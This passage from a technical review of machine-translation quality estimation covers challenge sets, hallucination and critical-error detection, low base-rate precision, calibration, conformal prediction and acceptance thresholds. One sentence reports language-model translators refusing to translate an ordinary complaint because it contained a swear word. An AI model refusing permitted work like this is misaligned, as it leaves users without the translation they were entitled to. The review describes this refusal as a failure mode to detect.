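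MetricX-24's results differed by translation direction, which its average does not show. Replacing the reference did 1.68 times as much damage as replacing the source for translations into English, while the two did about equal damage for translations out of English. Gain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on whichever text is in English, but note that only a test on language pairs without English could distinguish this from other explanations.

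The experiment doesn't show how these systems would use the source if they had no reference. A reference is easier to compare with the translation because both are in the same language, and a model that learned to depend on references might have learned to use the source better if it had been trained without them. An unrelated source is also a crude test, because an estimator may detect that a sentence about trains doesn't translate one about cooking, yet still accept "Spanish" as a translation of "italiano".

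Similar evidence exists for judge models, but it is old. Gain and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Huang and others in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored translations with different combinations of inputs. Its accuracy at ranking systems fell from 0.891 with the translation and a reference to 0.876 when the researchers added the source. The researchers also found that even strong models of the time could overlook information in the source when looking for conspicuous errors.

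### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

An estimator that has learned shortcuts from one kind of text should do worse on another. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, a 2024 paper by Zouhar and others that WMT lists as a model for challenge sets, concerns this problem. Lavie and colleagues, citing work by Zouhar and others from that year, say that trained estimators do worse on unfamiliar subjects and tend to reproduce the typical quality of each language in their training data.

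The second weakness can lead to bad decisions even when an estimator ranks translations correctly within a language. Suppose it has learned that translations into Icelandic are usually poor and subtracts ten points from all of them. The best Icelandic translation still ranks first among them, but a business that accepts everything above 80 will send many good Icelandic translations to an editor.

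African languages are a difficult test because most estimators have had few or no ratings in these languages to learn from. SSA-MTE, another of the 2025 challenge sets, contains 12,768 human ratings for 11 language pairs. Most systems had correlations below 0.4 with these ratings, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlations were around 0.1. The simple metric chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the best trained entry.

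The result is more convincing because these ratings are for real translations rather than artificial errors. However, it doesn't separate the effects of unfamiliar languages from those of unfamiliar subjects or noisy ratings.

### Artificial and real errors

The mistakes in challenge sets may differ from those that real translation systems make. Some ACES examples contain nonsense words that a program made by swapping parts of words, which a modern system would rarely produce. An estimator might fail on these and still be useful in practice. An estimator can also do well on a challenge set but miss errors in real translations. Most neural metrics had little trouble with changed numbers in a 2021 test, but Moghe and colleagues considered that test too simple because it made only one small change to an otherwise good translation.

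ACES partly addresses the objection by including real hallucinations and overly literal translations from machine output. In many examples the better translation also has flaws, as often happens in practice. But a challenge set's builders choose the proportion of each type of error. About two thirds of the ACES examples are mistranslations, and 999 are omissions. A failure rate on such a set shows that a weakness exists, but not how many bad translations that weakness would let through in a company's ordinary work.

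The 2025 competition accidentally produced a more natural test. Some translation systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri (a language of India and Nepal), or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well estimators detected catastrophic translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. Many of the catastrophic translations for these three languages involved the wrong language, dialect or script. The table gives F1 percentages.

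| Estimator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of human ratings | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look, because the source-only sentinel, which can't tell a good translation from a bad one, still got 76%. Many other systems got the same figure, probably because their best strategy was to flag everything. If 61% of the translations are catastrophic, flagging all of them finds every catastrophic one with a precision of 61%, which gives an F1 of 76%. Claude 4's 77% is therefore barely better than flagging every translation.

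The estimators differ much more on Serbian. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 came fairly close to the human ratings, while GEMBA-v2, which uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, missed or wrongly flagged many translations. All these figures overstate the estimators' performance, because the organisers chose each estimator's cut-off using the same translations they tested it on.

Some of the failures may come from incomplete instructions. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a judge model can't treat Latin letters as an error unless it is told that the client wants Cyrillic. A developer who knows about the requirement could check it more reliably with a short program that counts Cyrillic letters than with any of these estimators. Detecting the wrong dialect of Arabic is harder, because both varieties use the same script and share many words.

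GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are models from 2025, and none of these tests covers the judge models that led the 2026 competition. Newer models may do better, since the stronger judges did well in Metzger's Pali study and the 2026 leaders agreed with people about individual translations far more than CometKiwi did. But neither result measures how often these models would miss a changed number or an irrelevant ending. For 2026, WMT invited challenge sets for all its main tasks, including detecting error-free segments, where a missed error may reach readers unchecked.

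## Detecting rare and severe errors

An estimator can agree well with human ratings overall and still miss the worst translations, because these are rare. Suppose people's scores for 999 ordinary translations average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and an estimator's scores correlate with them at 0.80. The thousandth translation is nonsense, and people give it 0, but the estimator gives it an average score. Including this translation lowers the correlation only to 0.78.

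Very bad translations can also make an estimator look better than it is. Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, report a correlation of 0.91 for Romanian to English. They suggest that some of the translations were unrelated to their sources and therefore easy to detect. An estimator can get a high correlation by separating such translations from the rest, even if it ranks the rest poorly.

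### Hallucinations and critical errors

In translation, a hallucination is output detached from the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows, which was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Some hallucinations keep a little of the source, as when a complaint about Stockholm bus fares became a description of a hotel in Stockholm. Others repeat the same phrase, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

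A critical error can be much smaller than a hallucination. If "take 5 mg" becomes "take 50 mg", almost everything in the translation is still right, so a detector that compares overall meaning may miss the extra zero even if it catches the sentence about hotel staff. WMT's 2021 competition defined critical errors as misleading changes of meaning that could have consequences for health, safety, legal matters, reputation, religion or money. It covered errors in names, numbers and negation, as well as toxic language and safety risks. Some errors can fit both categories, such as an insult that the model invented.

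### Natural hallucinations in German-to-English translation

Hallucinations are so rare that earlier researchers often disrupted translation models to produce more of them. Guerreiro and colleagues instead trained an ordinary German-to-English model on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest. After removing poorly matched pairs, they had about 1.3 million translations. They used ten detection methods to select suspicious ones, and professional translators labelled 3,415 of these. Even among these, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations.

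The best method for detecting hallucinations without a reference was the translation model's average log-probability, which did about as well as COMET with a reference. COMET-QE, a 2020 estimator trained on human ratings, was good at finding ordinary errors, but it found less than half as many hallucinations as simple confidence measures and missed almost all the fully detached ones. Guerreiro and colleagues think this is because its training data contained few terrible translations. The number of hallucinations that all ten methods missed is unknown, because the translators only labelled translations that at least one method had flagged.

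Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tried other detectors on the same data. One uses the translation model's internal calculations to measure how much the source contributed to each word of the translation. Another, LaBSE, turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures their similarity. A third uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and checks whether the source and the translation imply each other. The table shows the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations when each detector's cut-off was set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

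| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Implication in both directions | 24.1% | 60.4% |

Flagging every translation in this dataset would give a precision of about 9%, so several of the figures for all hallucinations are poor. All the detectors except COMET-QE did much better on fully detached translations. LaBSE was the best detector in both columns, but it missed most errors that were not hallucinations, so it is a poor substitute for a general estimator.

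### Results in more languages

These conclusions came from one language pair and one translation model. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 translation directions with NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model from Meta. Sixteen of the directions were to and from English, paired with five languages that had plentiful training data and three that had little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two were between Spanish and Yoruba. For each direction, one professional translator marked hallucinations and omissions in 144 to 197 translations, and a second reviewed the marks.

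The table shows how often each detector correctly ranked two translations that differed in the severity of their hallucinations or omissions. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Plentiful training data | Little training data |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Implication in both directions | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |

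The implication model was almost useless for the languages with little data, while average log-probability hardly changed, since it doesn't depend on how well another model handles the language. For hallucinations alone, average log-probability scored 0.79 over all directions and COMET-QE 0.75, a much smaller gap than in the German study. For omissions alone, average log-probability fell to 0.56, since a model can assign high probability to every word it writes and still leave out half the sentence.

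BLASER 2.0-QE, an earlier version of the BLASER 3 estimator, did best for both groups of languages. Like COMET-QE, it is a trained estimator, but it predicts how similar two texts are in meaning. COMET-QE's failure in the German study therefore doesn't show that trained estimators in general can't detect hallucinations. Dale and colleagues also found that disrupting the translation model to cause more errors changed the ranking of detectors, which is a reason to prefer tests on natural hallucinations.

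### Language models as translators

Those studies used conventional translation systems. General language models make different mistakes, some of which *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes from work at the translation company Language Weaver. Some outputs were refusals, such as an apology for not translating a complaint about OneDrive that contained a swear word. Others began with a phrase like "Certainly!" before the translation. Fluent additions of a few words were the hardest to detect. One English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation specified that the program was North Korea's. That may be a correct guess from the context, but the source didn't name the country.

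Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors. The first was their company's estimator, which they trained further on artificial examples of added text. The second matches the words of the translation to those of the source and flags any two or more consecutive words without a match. They tested both on 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions. The estimator found four of the 22 and raised no false alarms. The word-matching check found 17 but also flagged 59 of the 175 translations without additions.

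Many of these false alarms came from imperfect matching. For example, the check flagged "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"), a reasonable translation of "get" that uses three words for one. In other translations, it flagged useful explanations, such as "pronto soccorso" ("emergency room") for the British abbreviation "A&E". The five additions it missed were single words, including "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking"), which was added to describe a sea view.

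The 197 translations date from 2023, so current models may make fewer such additions. Tencent's results suggest that the problem has become less common but still occurs. According to *Hy-MT3*, 21.2% of the outputs of Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter translation model contained omissions or additions in a test on 5,000 real-world texts. The new model reduced this share by 74%, to about 5.5%. Judge models, not people, counted these errors, so the figures depend on how well the judges detect them.

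Developers also use detectors to prevent hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes using BLASER 2.0-QE to collect a language model's hallucinated translations, then training the model to avoid similar output. However, hallucinations that BLASER misses never enter the training data.

### Critical errors are harder to find

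For WMT's first critical error task, in 2021, Specia and colleagues used Wikipedia comments translated from English into four languages. Three professional translators checked each translation, and it counted as having a critical error if at least two of them found one. The share of translations with a critical error ranged from 9% for Japanese to 28% for German. It was this high because the organisers had chosen comments likely to contain insults and names.

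They scored entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. With TP and FP as the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN as the numbers of translations correctly and wrongly left unflagged, the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations have critical errors. A detector that finds 195 of them and wrongly flags 105 of the other 700 has an MCC of 0.50. It misses about a third of the critical errors, and about a third of its alarms are false. The best scores in 2021 were close to 0.50 for German (0.55) and Czech (0.51), and much lower for Chinese (0.35) and Japanese (0.32).

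Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested how well several language models detect such errors in English-to-German translations. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. The table gives MCC on the same three datasets. SynCED-EnDe contains artificial errors that people have checked, and half its translations have an error.

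| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large (encoder) | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, majority of three answers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the task | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, trained on the task | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on SynCED-EnDe but scored 0.42 on the 2021 translations. A developer who had tested it only on SynCED-EnDe would have badly overestimated it. Chopra and colleagues conclude that language models outperform encoders, but on the 2021 data only the specially trained GPT-4o mini did so. They attribute the low scores there to subtler changes of meaning, though disagreement among the translators who labelled the data may also contribute.

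The small models did almost as well as GPT-4o on the 2021 data, and Gemma took about 0.4 seconds per translation on a MacBook. But models with about 0.6 billion parameters or fewer often failed to detect wrong names and numbers, which are among the errors that matter most. These tests didn't include the judge models that led WMT's 2026 competition.

### One hallucination in a thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a business has a million translations, of which one in a thousand is a hallucination. Its detector catches 90% of the hallucinations (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the other translations.

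| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Other translations | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flagged translations are hallucinations, a precision of 4.3%. In general:

precision = recall × error rate ÷ (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the translations were hallucinations. So a precision figure from a dataset like SynCED-EnDe, or from the suspicious translations that Guerreiro and colleagues selected, doesn't apply to ordinary use. To reach 50% precision on the million translations, the business would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09% without losing any recall.

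A precision of 4.3% can still be useful, because reviewers would find 90% of the hallucinations by reading about 2% of the translations. If that is too expensive, the business can translate the flagged texts again automatically. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this with 200 translations that had low average log-probabilities. They generated ten alternatives for each by leaving dropout on, and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds, and almost all the originally correct translations stayed correct. COMET-QE could choose a good alternative even though it was bad at detecting hallucinations.

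### What a second check adds

The business could also run a second detector on the 20,880 flagged translations and act only on those it flags too. If the second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 810 of the 900 hallucinations and only about 400 of the 19,980 false alarms. Precision rises from 4.3% to 67%, but missed hallucinations also rise, from 100 to 190.

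In practice, both detectors often wrongly flag the same translations. In one HalOmi example, NLLB-200 correctly translated the English comment ":::Jeez." into Spanish as "Dios mío.", but both average log-probability and LaBSE gave it a low score, probably because slang has many possible meanings. By contrast, the one-word sentence "Kemet." had a very low log-probability but a perfect LaBSE score, so a second check would have cleared it. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 9,990 remain, and precision is at most 8.3% even if it confirms all 900 hallucinations.

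The alternative is to act when either detector flags a translation. If the detectors make mistakes independently, this catches 990 of the 1,000 hallucinations but raises false alarms to about 39,600. If both detectors miss the same hallucinations, the second detector adds only false alarms.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that requiring COMET-QE to agree with average log-probability would lose nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability caught. They recommend acting when either method flags a translation, because COMET-QE is better at catching repetitive output and log-probability is better at catching the rest. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) also reports consistent gains from combining detectors on two human-labelled datasets.

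Vasileva and Sim's two detectors also complemented each other. Across all their data, the estimator caught 33% of the outputs with added text and the word-matching check caught 77%. If the detectors' misses were independent, together they would catch about 85% (1 − 0.67 × 0.23), and they caught 88%. But nearly half of the outputs with added text were artificial examples with stock openings such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:", and the word-matching check caught all of them. Of the 22 small additions, the estimator caught none that the word-matching check missed.

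Running the same judge model again would probably add little, since it is likely to repeat many of its mistakes. A short program that compares the numbers in the source and the translation may be a better second check for a changed dose, because it doesn't depend on a model's representation of meaning. But it would raise false alarms of its own, such as flagging a correct conversion of 100 feet to 30.5 metres.

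## Calibration and the decision to accept a translation

A translation company usually sets a threshold for quality scores, accepts translations that score above it and sends the rest to an editor. Researchers call this selective prediction. The best threshold depends on how many of the accepted translations turn out to be wrong, and on how the cost of publishing an error compares with the cost of paying an editor to read a translation that needed no changes.

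### Errors among the accepted translations

Suppose a company has 1,000 translated segments, of which 300 are error-free. It ranks them by an estimator's score and considers several thresholds:

| Segments accepted | Error-free | With errors | Share of accepted segments with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 250 | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| 400 | 250 | 150 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 70% |

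Plotting the last column against the first shows how error changes with the share of outputs accepted. If the estimator is useful, the curve starts low and rises as the company accepts more. A useless estimator gives a flat curve, at 70% in this example, because the accepted segments are no better than the rest.

If publishing an error costs ten times as much as an unnecessary review, accepting 100 segments costs 5 × 10 + 205 = 255 units. This counts 5 published errors and 205 error-free segments that still go to an editor. Accepting 250 costs 600 units and reviewing everything costs 300, so accepting 100 is the cheapest of the three. If the two mistakes cost the same, accepting 250 is cheapest. If an error costs more than 19 times as much as an unnecessary review, reviewing everything is cheapest.

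With calibrated probabilities, the company wouldn't need the table. It could accept a segment whenever the expected cost of an error is below the expected cost of an unnecessary review. If p is the probability of an error, and an error costs ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the company would accept the segment when 10p < 1 − p, or when p is below 1/11 (about 9%).

Most estimators don't produce such probabilities, so the company needs a sample of its own translations that people have checked. Garland and Berger describe two ways to use it. A company that has the budget to review 30% of its segments finds the threshold that sends the worst-scoring 30% to editors, then counts the errors left in the rest. A company with a quality target finds the threshold that leaves, say, two flawed segments per hundred, then counts how many it must review. Both calculations assume that editors correct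 every error in the segments they read.

The sample should match the company's work in language pair, subject and type of content, and come from the same translation system. Garland and Berger's preliminary tests suggest it needs at least about 50 flawed segments and 50 error-free ones.

The share of accepted segments that contain errors also depends on the proportion of all segments that are error-free. At the threshold that accepts 250 segments, the estimator in the example accepts two thirds of the error-free segments and one in 14 of the flawed ones. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that the share of translations with no marked errors ranged from 19.1% in a Chinese-to-English collection to 63.2% in a set of chats translated into English. With the same acceptance rates, flawed segments would make up 31% of the accepted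 segments in the first collection and 6% in the second.

This proportion can change whenever a developer updates the translation system. According to *Hy-MT3*, judge models gave perfect scores to 25.5% of the outputs of Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter model and 40.6% of its successor's. The acceptance rates may change too, because better systems tend to make subtler errors. A company should therefore recheck its threshold after an update.

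### Stated and observed uncertainty

Calibration error measures the gap between an estimator's predictions and what people observe. When the predictions are probabilities, researchers group translations with similar values. If an estimator gives 200 translations about a 90% chance of being error-free and 150 of them are, the observed rate is 75% and the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all groups, weighted by group size.

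A quality score such as 80 out of 100 isn't a probability, so researchers add a prediction interval, a range that should contain the human score with a stated probability. If an estimator is calibrated, about 90% of its 90% intervals contain the human score. With M different probability levels, the calibration error is:

calibration error = (1 ÷ M) × Σ |share of intervals that contain the human score − stated level|

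If the 50% intervals contain the human score 40% of the time and the 90% intervals contain it 70% of the time, the average calibration error is (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15. The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval from 0 to 100 always contains the human score but is useless for deciding whether to accept a translation.

Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, added intervals to the scores from COMET, the neural metric that uses a reference. They scored each translation 100 times with dropout switched on, or once with each of five separately trained copies of COMET. The variation among these scores reflects the metric's uncertainty, not the translation model's. They treated the scores as normally distributed, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. They also used a separate set of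 rated translations to adjust the variance and reduce the calibration error.

One example is a poor Russian translation that renders "She said, 'That's not going to work'" as roughly "that's not willing to work". COMET gave it 0.586, while the human score was −0.815 on a standardised scale. The new method gave it 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which includes the human score. A correct translation got a much narrower interval, from 0.673 to 1.374.

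Across nine language pairs, the dropout method had a calibration error of 0.011 to 0.024, compared with 0.028 to 0.090 for a simple baseline that gave every translation an interval of the same width. But the correlation between the dropout method's estimated uncertainty and the size of its mistakes was only 0.015 to 0.284. It was higher, 0.31 and 0.41, on two language pairs with MQM ratings. The intervals could therefore be about right on average without showing which scores to distrust.

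An interval around a predicted score can change which translations a company reviews first. Suppose one translation has a predicted score of 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another has 85 with a standard deviation of 20. The chance that the true score is below 70 is about 2% for the first and 23% for the second, so the translation with the higher predicted score is riskier. Glushkova and colleagues ranked English-to-German translations by this kind of risk, using another system's output in place of a human reference. They found more of the worst 2% of translations this way than by ranking on COMET's score.

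Most of the other tests used human references, which reduce uncertainty. In one test, the average predicted variance fell from 0.825 with one reference to 0.702 with three. An estimator with no reference would probably need wider intervals.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for making intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to COMET scores for 16 language pairs. It works as follows:

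1. Collect n translations with human scores that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. For each one, divide the size of the prediction error by the uncertainty that the metric stated: r = |human score − predicted score| ÷ stated uncertainty.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals.
4. Sort the n values of r from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
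5. Give each new translation the interval: predicted score ± q × stated uncertainty.

With 999 calibration translations and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest value. If q is 1.8 and a new translation has a predicted score of 75 with a stated uncertainty of 6, its interval is 75 ± 10.8, or 64.2 to 85.8.

The reason this works is simple. If the new translation is the same kind of case as the 999 others, its own r is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the interval contains the human score. The general guarantee is:

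1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains the human score ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 999 calibration translations, the probability that the interval contains the true quality score is between 90% and 90.1%. This guarantee holds however bad the metric is, because a bad metric produces wider intervals.

Zerva and Martins compared several ways to obtain the stated uncertainty. The table shows how often 90% intervals contained the human score at first, after an adjustment that minimised calibration error, and after conformal prediction. The last column gives the final average width of the intervals on the standardised scale.

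| Source of the stated uncertainty | Original | Calibration error minimised | Conformal | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 2.63 |
| Five separately trained models | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 3.07 |
| A model that also predicts its own variance | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 2.30 |
| A second model that predicts the size of the error | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 2.49 |

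The dropout intervals had to become eight times wider. Minimising calibration error made the last two methods worse at the 90% level, probably because that measure averages over all levels, including many that a user doesn't need.

The final intervals are also very wide. If the human scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same interval for every translation would have to be about 3.3 wide to contain 90% of them. The narrowest intervals in the table are only about 30% narrower than that, even though COMET had a reference. Part of the width comes from noise in the human scores, which no metric can predict.

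The guarantee depends on new translations being exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that shuffling the two together wouldn't change their statistical properties. A new translation system or an unfamiliar subject can break this assumption, and the intervals don't show when this has happened.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all translations. With the dropout method, intervals contained the human score 95% to 98% of the time for translations out of English, but only 81% to 89% for translations into English, with Tamil to English the lowest. Zerva and Martins fixed this by calculating a separate q for each language pair, which brought every pair to between 89% and 92%.

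The conformal intervals were least reliable for bad translations, which are the ones a company most needs to catch. For translations with human scores of −1.5 or lower, the original intervals contained the human score less than half the time. A separate q for each level of quality would help, but nobody knows the true quality of a new translation, so the researchers had to choose q from the predicted quality. This raised the share of intervals that contained the human score, but it was still far below 90%.

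Intervals can also mislead a company that uses them to decide what to publish, because their guarantee covers all the translations together, not the accepted ones alone. Suppose the company has 1,000 translations with 90% intervals and accepts the 100 whose intervals are entirely above 85. About 100 of the 1,000 intervals will miss the human score. If 30 of these belong to accepted translations that people scored below 85, then 30% of what the company publishes is below its threshold, even though the guarantee still holds. To control that error, the company needs to measure on its own translations how the error rate among accepted translations changes with the share it accepts.

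### Recognising error-free translations

Publishing translations without an editor requires an estimator to tell excellent translations from good ones, which is harder than telling good from bad. Agrawal and colleagues compared several German translations of each English source. The table shows how well three reference-free estimators' scores correlated with MQM ratings, for all translations and then for only those sources whose translations had no major errors.

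| Estimator | All translations | No major errors |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.411 | 0.182 |

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the remaining translations differ little in quality and many have the same human score.

They also converted the scores of 15 metrics and estimators to a scale from 0 to 1 and checked whether error-free translations got at least 0.99. On nine of the 15, error-free translations scored lower. This tests calibration rather than discrimination, so an estimator could fail it and still separate error-free translations from flawed ones. But the result shows that it is risky to read a score of 0.85 as "85% correct" or to wait for a perfect score before publishing.

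Among the systems that did use the top of the scale, MetricX and the smaller version of xCOMET missed many error-free translations but wrongly rated fewer translations as perfect. GEMBA-MQM identified more of the error-free translations and had the best F1. But it uses GPT-4 as its judge, and it often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations where people had found some. A company that translates and checks with the same model could therefore publish errors that a different judge would catch.

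WMT's 2026 task on detecting error-free segments requires a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free only if annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. A segment with a score of 92 and one minor error fails, as does one with a score of 80 and no marked errors. Errors include problems with style, formality and local conventions. Segments often contain several sentences, so one error can disqualify a whole passage. Participants can't use references, and WMT supplied no training data made for the task.

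The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which WMT had also used for critical errors in 2021. WMT chose it because one label is likely to be much more common than the other. In the example of 1,000 segments, a program that labelled every segment as flawed would be right 70% of the time. WMT includes such a program as a baseline. Its MCC works out to zero divided by zero, which evaluators usually count as zero.

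The estimator that accepts 250 segments does much better. It correctly accepts 200 and wrongly accepts 50, and it correctly rejects 650 and wrongly rejects 100:

MCC = (200 × 650 − 50 × 100) ÷ √(250 × 300 × 700 × 750) = 0.63

That is a fairly strong correlation, yet one accepted segment in five has an error. Accepting only 100 segments lowers the MCC to 0.47, although just 5% of those segments have errors. Accepting 400 gives an MCC of 0.58. A participant who wanted the highest MCC would choose the threshold that accepts 250, but a company for which errors cost ten times as much as unnecessary reviews would do better to accept 100. WMT also planned to calculate precision, the share of accepted segments that are error-free, which matters more to a company that publishes without an editor.

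### Why equal ROC curves can hide a fragile threshold

An ROC curve plots the share of flawed segments that an estimator flags against the share of error-free segments that it flags, at every threshold. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how close together they are.

Suppose estimators A and B rank the 1,000 segments in exactly the same order but use different scales:

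| Segments accepted | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 97 |
| 250 | 85 | 96 |
| 400 | 75 | 95 |

A and B have identical ROC curves. But if the company sets B's threshold one point too low, at 95 instead of 96, B accepts 400 segments instead of 250, and the errors that reach readers rise from 50 to 150. Lowering A's threshold from 85 to 84 makes it accept only about 15 more segments, if the scores in that range are evenly spread.

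Garland and Berger considered sensitivity to the threshold when they built Pterodactyl, their low-cost entry in the 2026 competition. Two candidate systems had similar ROC curves on earlier data. The first had a slightly higher best MCC, but the second stayed close to its best MCC over a wider range of thresholds. They preferred the second because WMT was using contrastive ESA for the first time, so the best threshold on older ratings might no longer be the best. The final system prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without asking it to list errors, and its thresholds for detecting error-free segments are based on patterns in the 2025 data.

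FACET also uses a judge model and accepts only segments in which the judge flags no errors, so its results depend on how readily the judge flags them. If the judge flagged every debatable comma, FACET would accept almost no segments.

The area under the ROC curve can also hide a difference that matters when deciding which translations to accept. On one system's Chinese-to-English output, CometKiwi had an area of 0.794 and prismSrc, an estimator based on a translation model, had 0.744. But Garland and Berger found that the two curves crossed. CometKiwi was better at identifying flawed segments among those with the worst scores, while prismSrc was better at identifying error-free segments among those with the best scores. A company that wanted to publish only a few very safe translations might therefore prefer prismSrc, despite its smaller area.

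Costs determine the best point on the curve. In Garland and Berger's example, a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and there are five error-free segments for every flawed one. The best threshold is where the curve's slope is:

(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error) × (error-free segments ÷ flawed segments) = 1/10 × 5 = 0.5

Flagging more segments is worthwhile only to the left of that point, where the curve is steeper. Beyond it, the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

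### The same score in different languages

A threshold that works for German may fail for Thai, even with the same estimator. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nine reference-free estimators on professional translations in 41,412 language directions. They assumed that these translations deserved scores close to 1. MetricX had the highest average, at only 0.62, while a large version of CometKiwi averaged 0.33. Scores tended to be higher when an estimator's documentation listed the target language as supported.

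No estimator gave the highest scores in every translation direction. ReMedy, a model trained to prefer better translations, gave the highest scores in 39.5% of directions, a small Qwen3 judge model in 29.0% and MetricX in 21.3%. Averaging the estimators didn't solve the problem, because weak estimators diluted the scores of stronger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing an estimator and a threshold for each direction.

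The case for separate thresholds is strong, but their test is a weak basis for choosing an estimator. It contains only translations they presumed good, so an estimator that gave everything a score of 1 would rank first in every translation direction. Some of the professional translations may also be worse than others, so a low score could be correct.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, dealt with both problems by controlling translation quality. They started with good translations in nine translation directions, inserted errors automatically, and had native speakers filter the results. They then combined these errors to make translations of known and comparable quality in each language. When they tested nine metrics, translations of equal quality got different scores in different languages.

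One possible correction is to subtract each language's average score. But if a company calculates that average from its own translations, the correction also removes real differences in quality. Suppose its system translates well into German and badly into Thai. After the correction, the average Thai translation gets the same score as the average German one, and the company publishes too many bad Thai translations. Liu and colleagues instead base their correction on the translations with controlled quality. Because their judge reports more errors in some languages than in others, Kim and colleagues, who developed FACET, rank translation systems only within a language pair.

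Setting a separate threshold for each language pair requires people to rate many segments. Garland and Berger recommend a minimum of 50 flawed and 50 error-free segments per pair. The 21 pairs in the 2026 competition would therefore need at least 2,100 rated segments, and the 41,412 directions that Ibrahim and colleagues tested would need more than four million.

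## What happens when translations are chosen to score well

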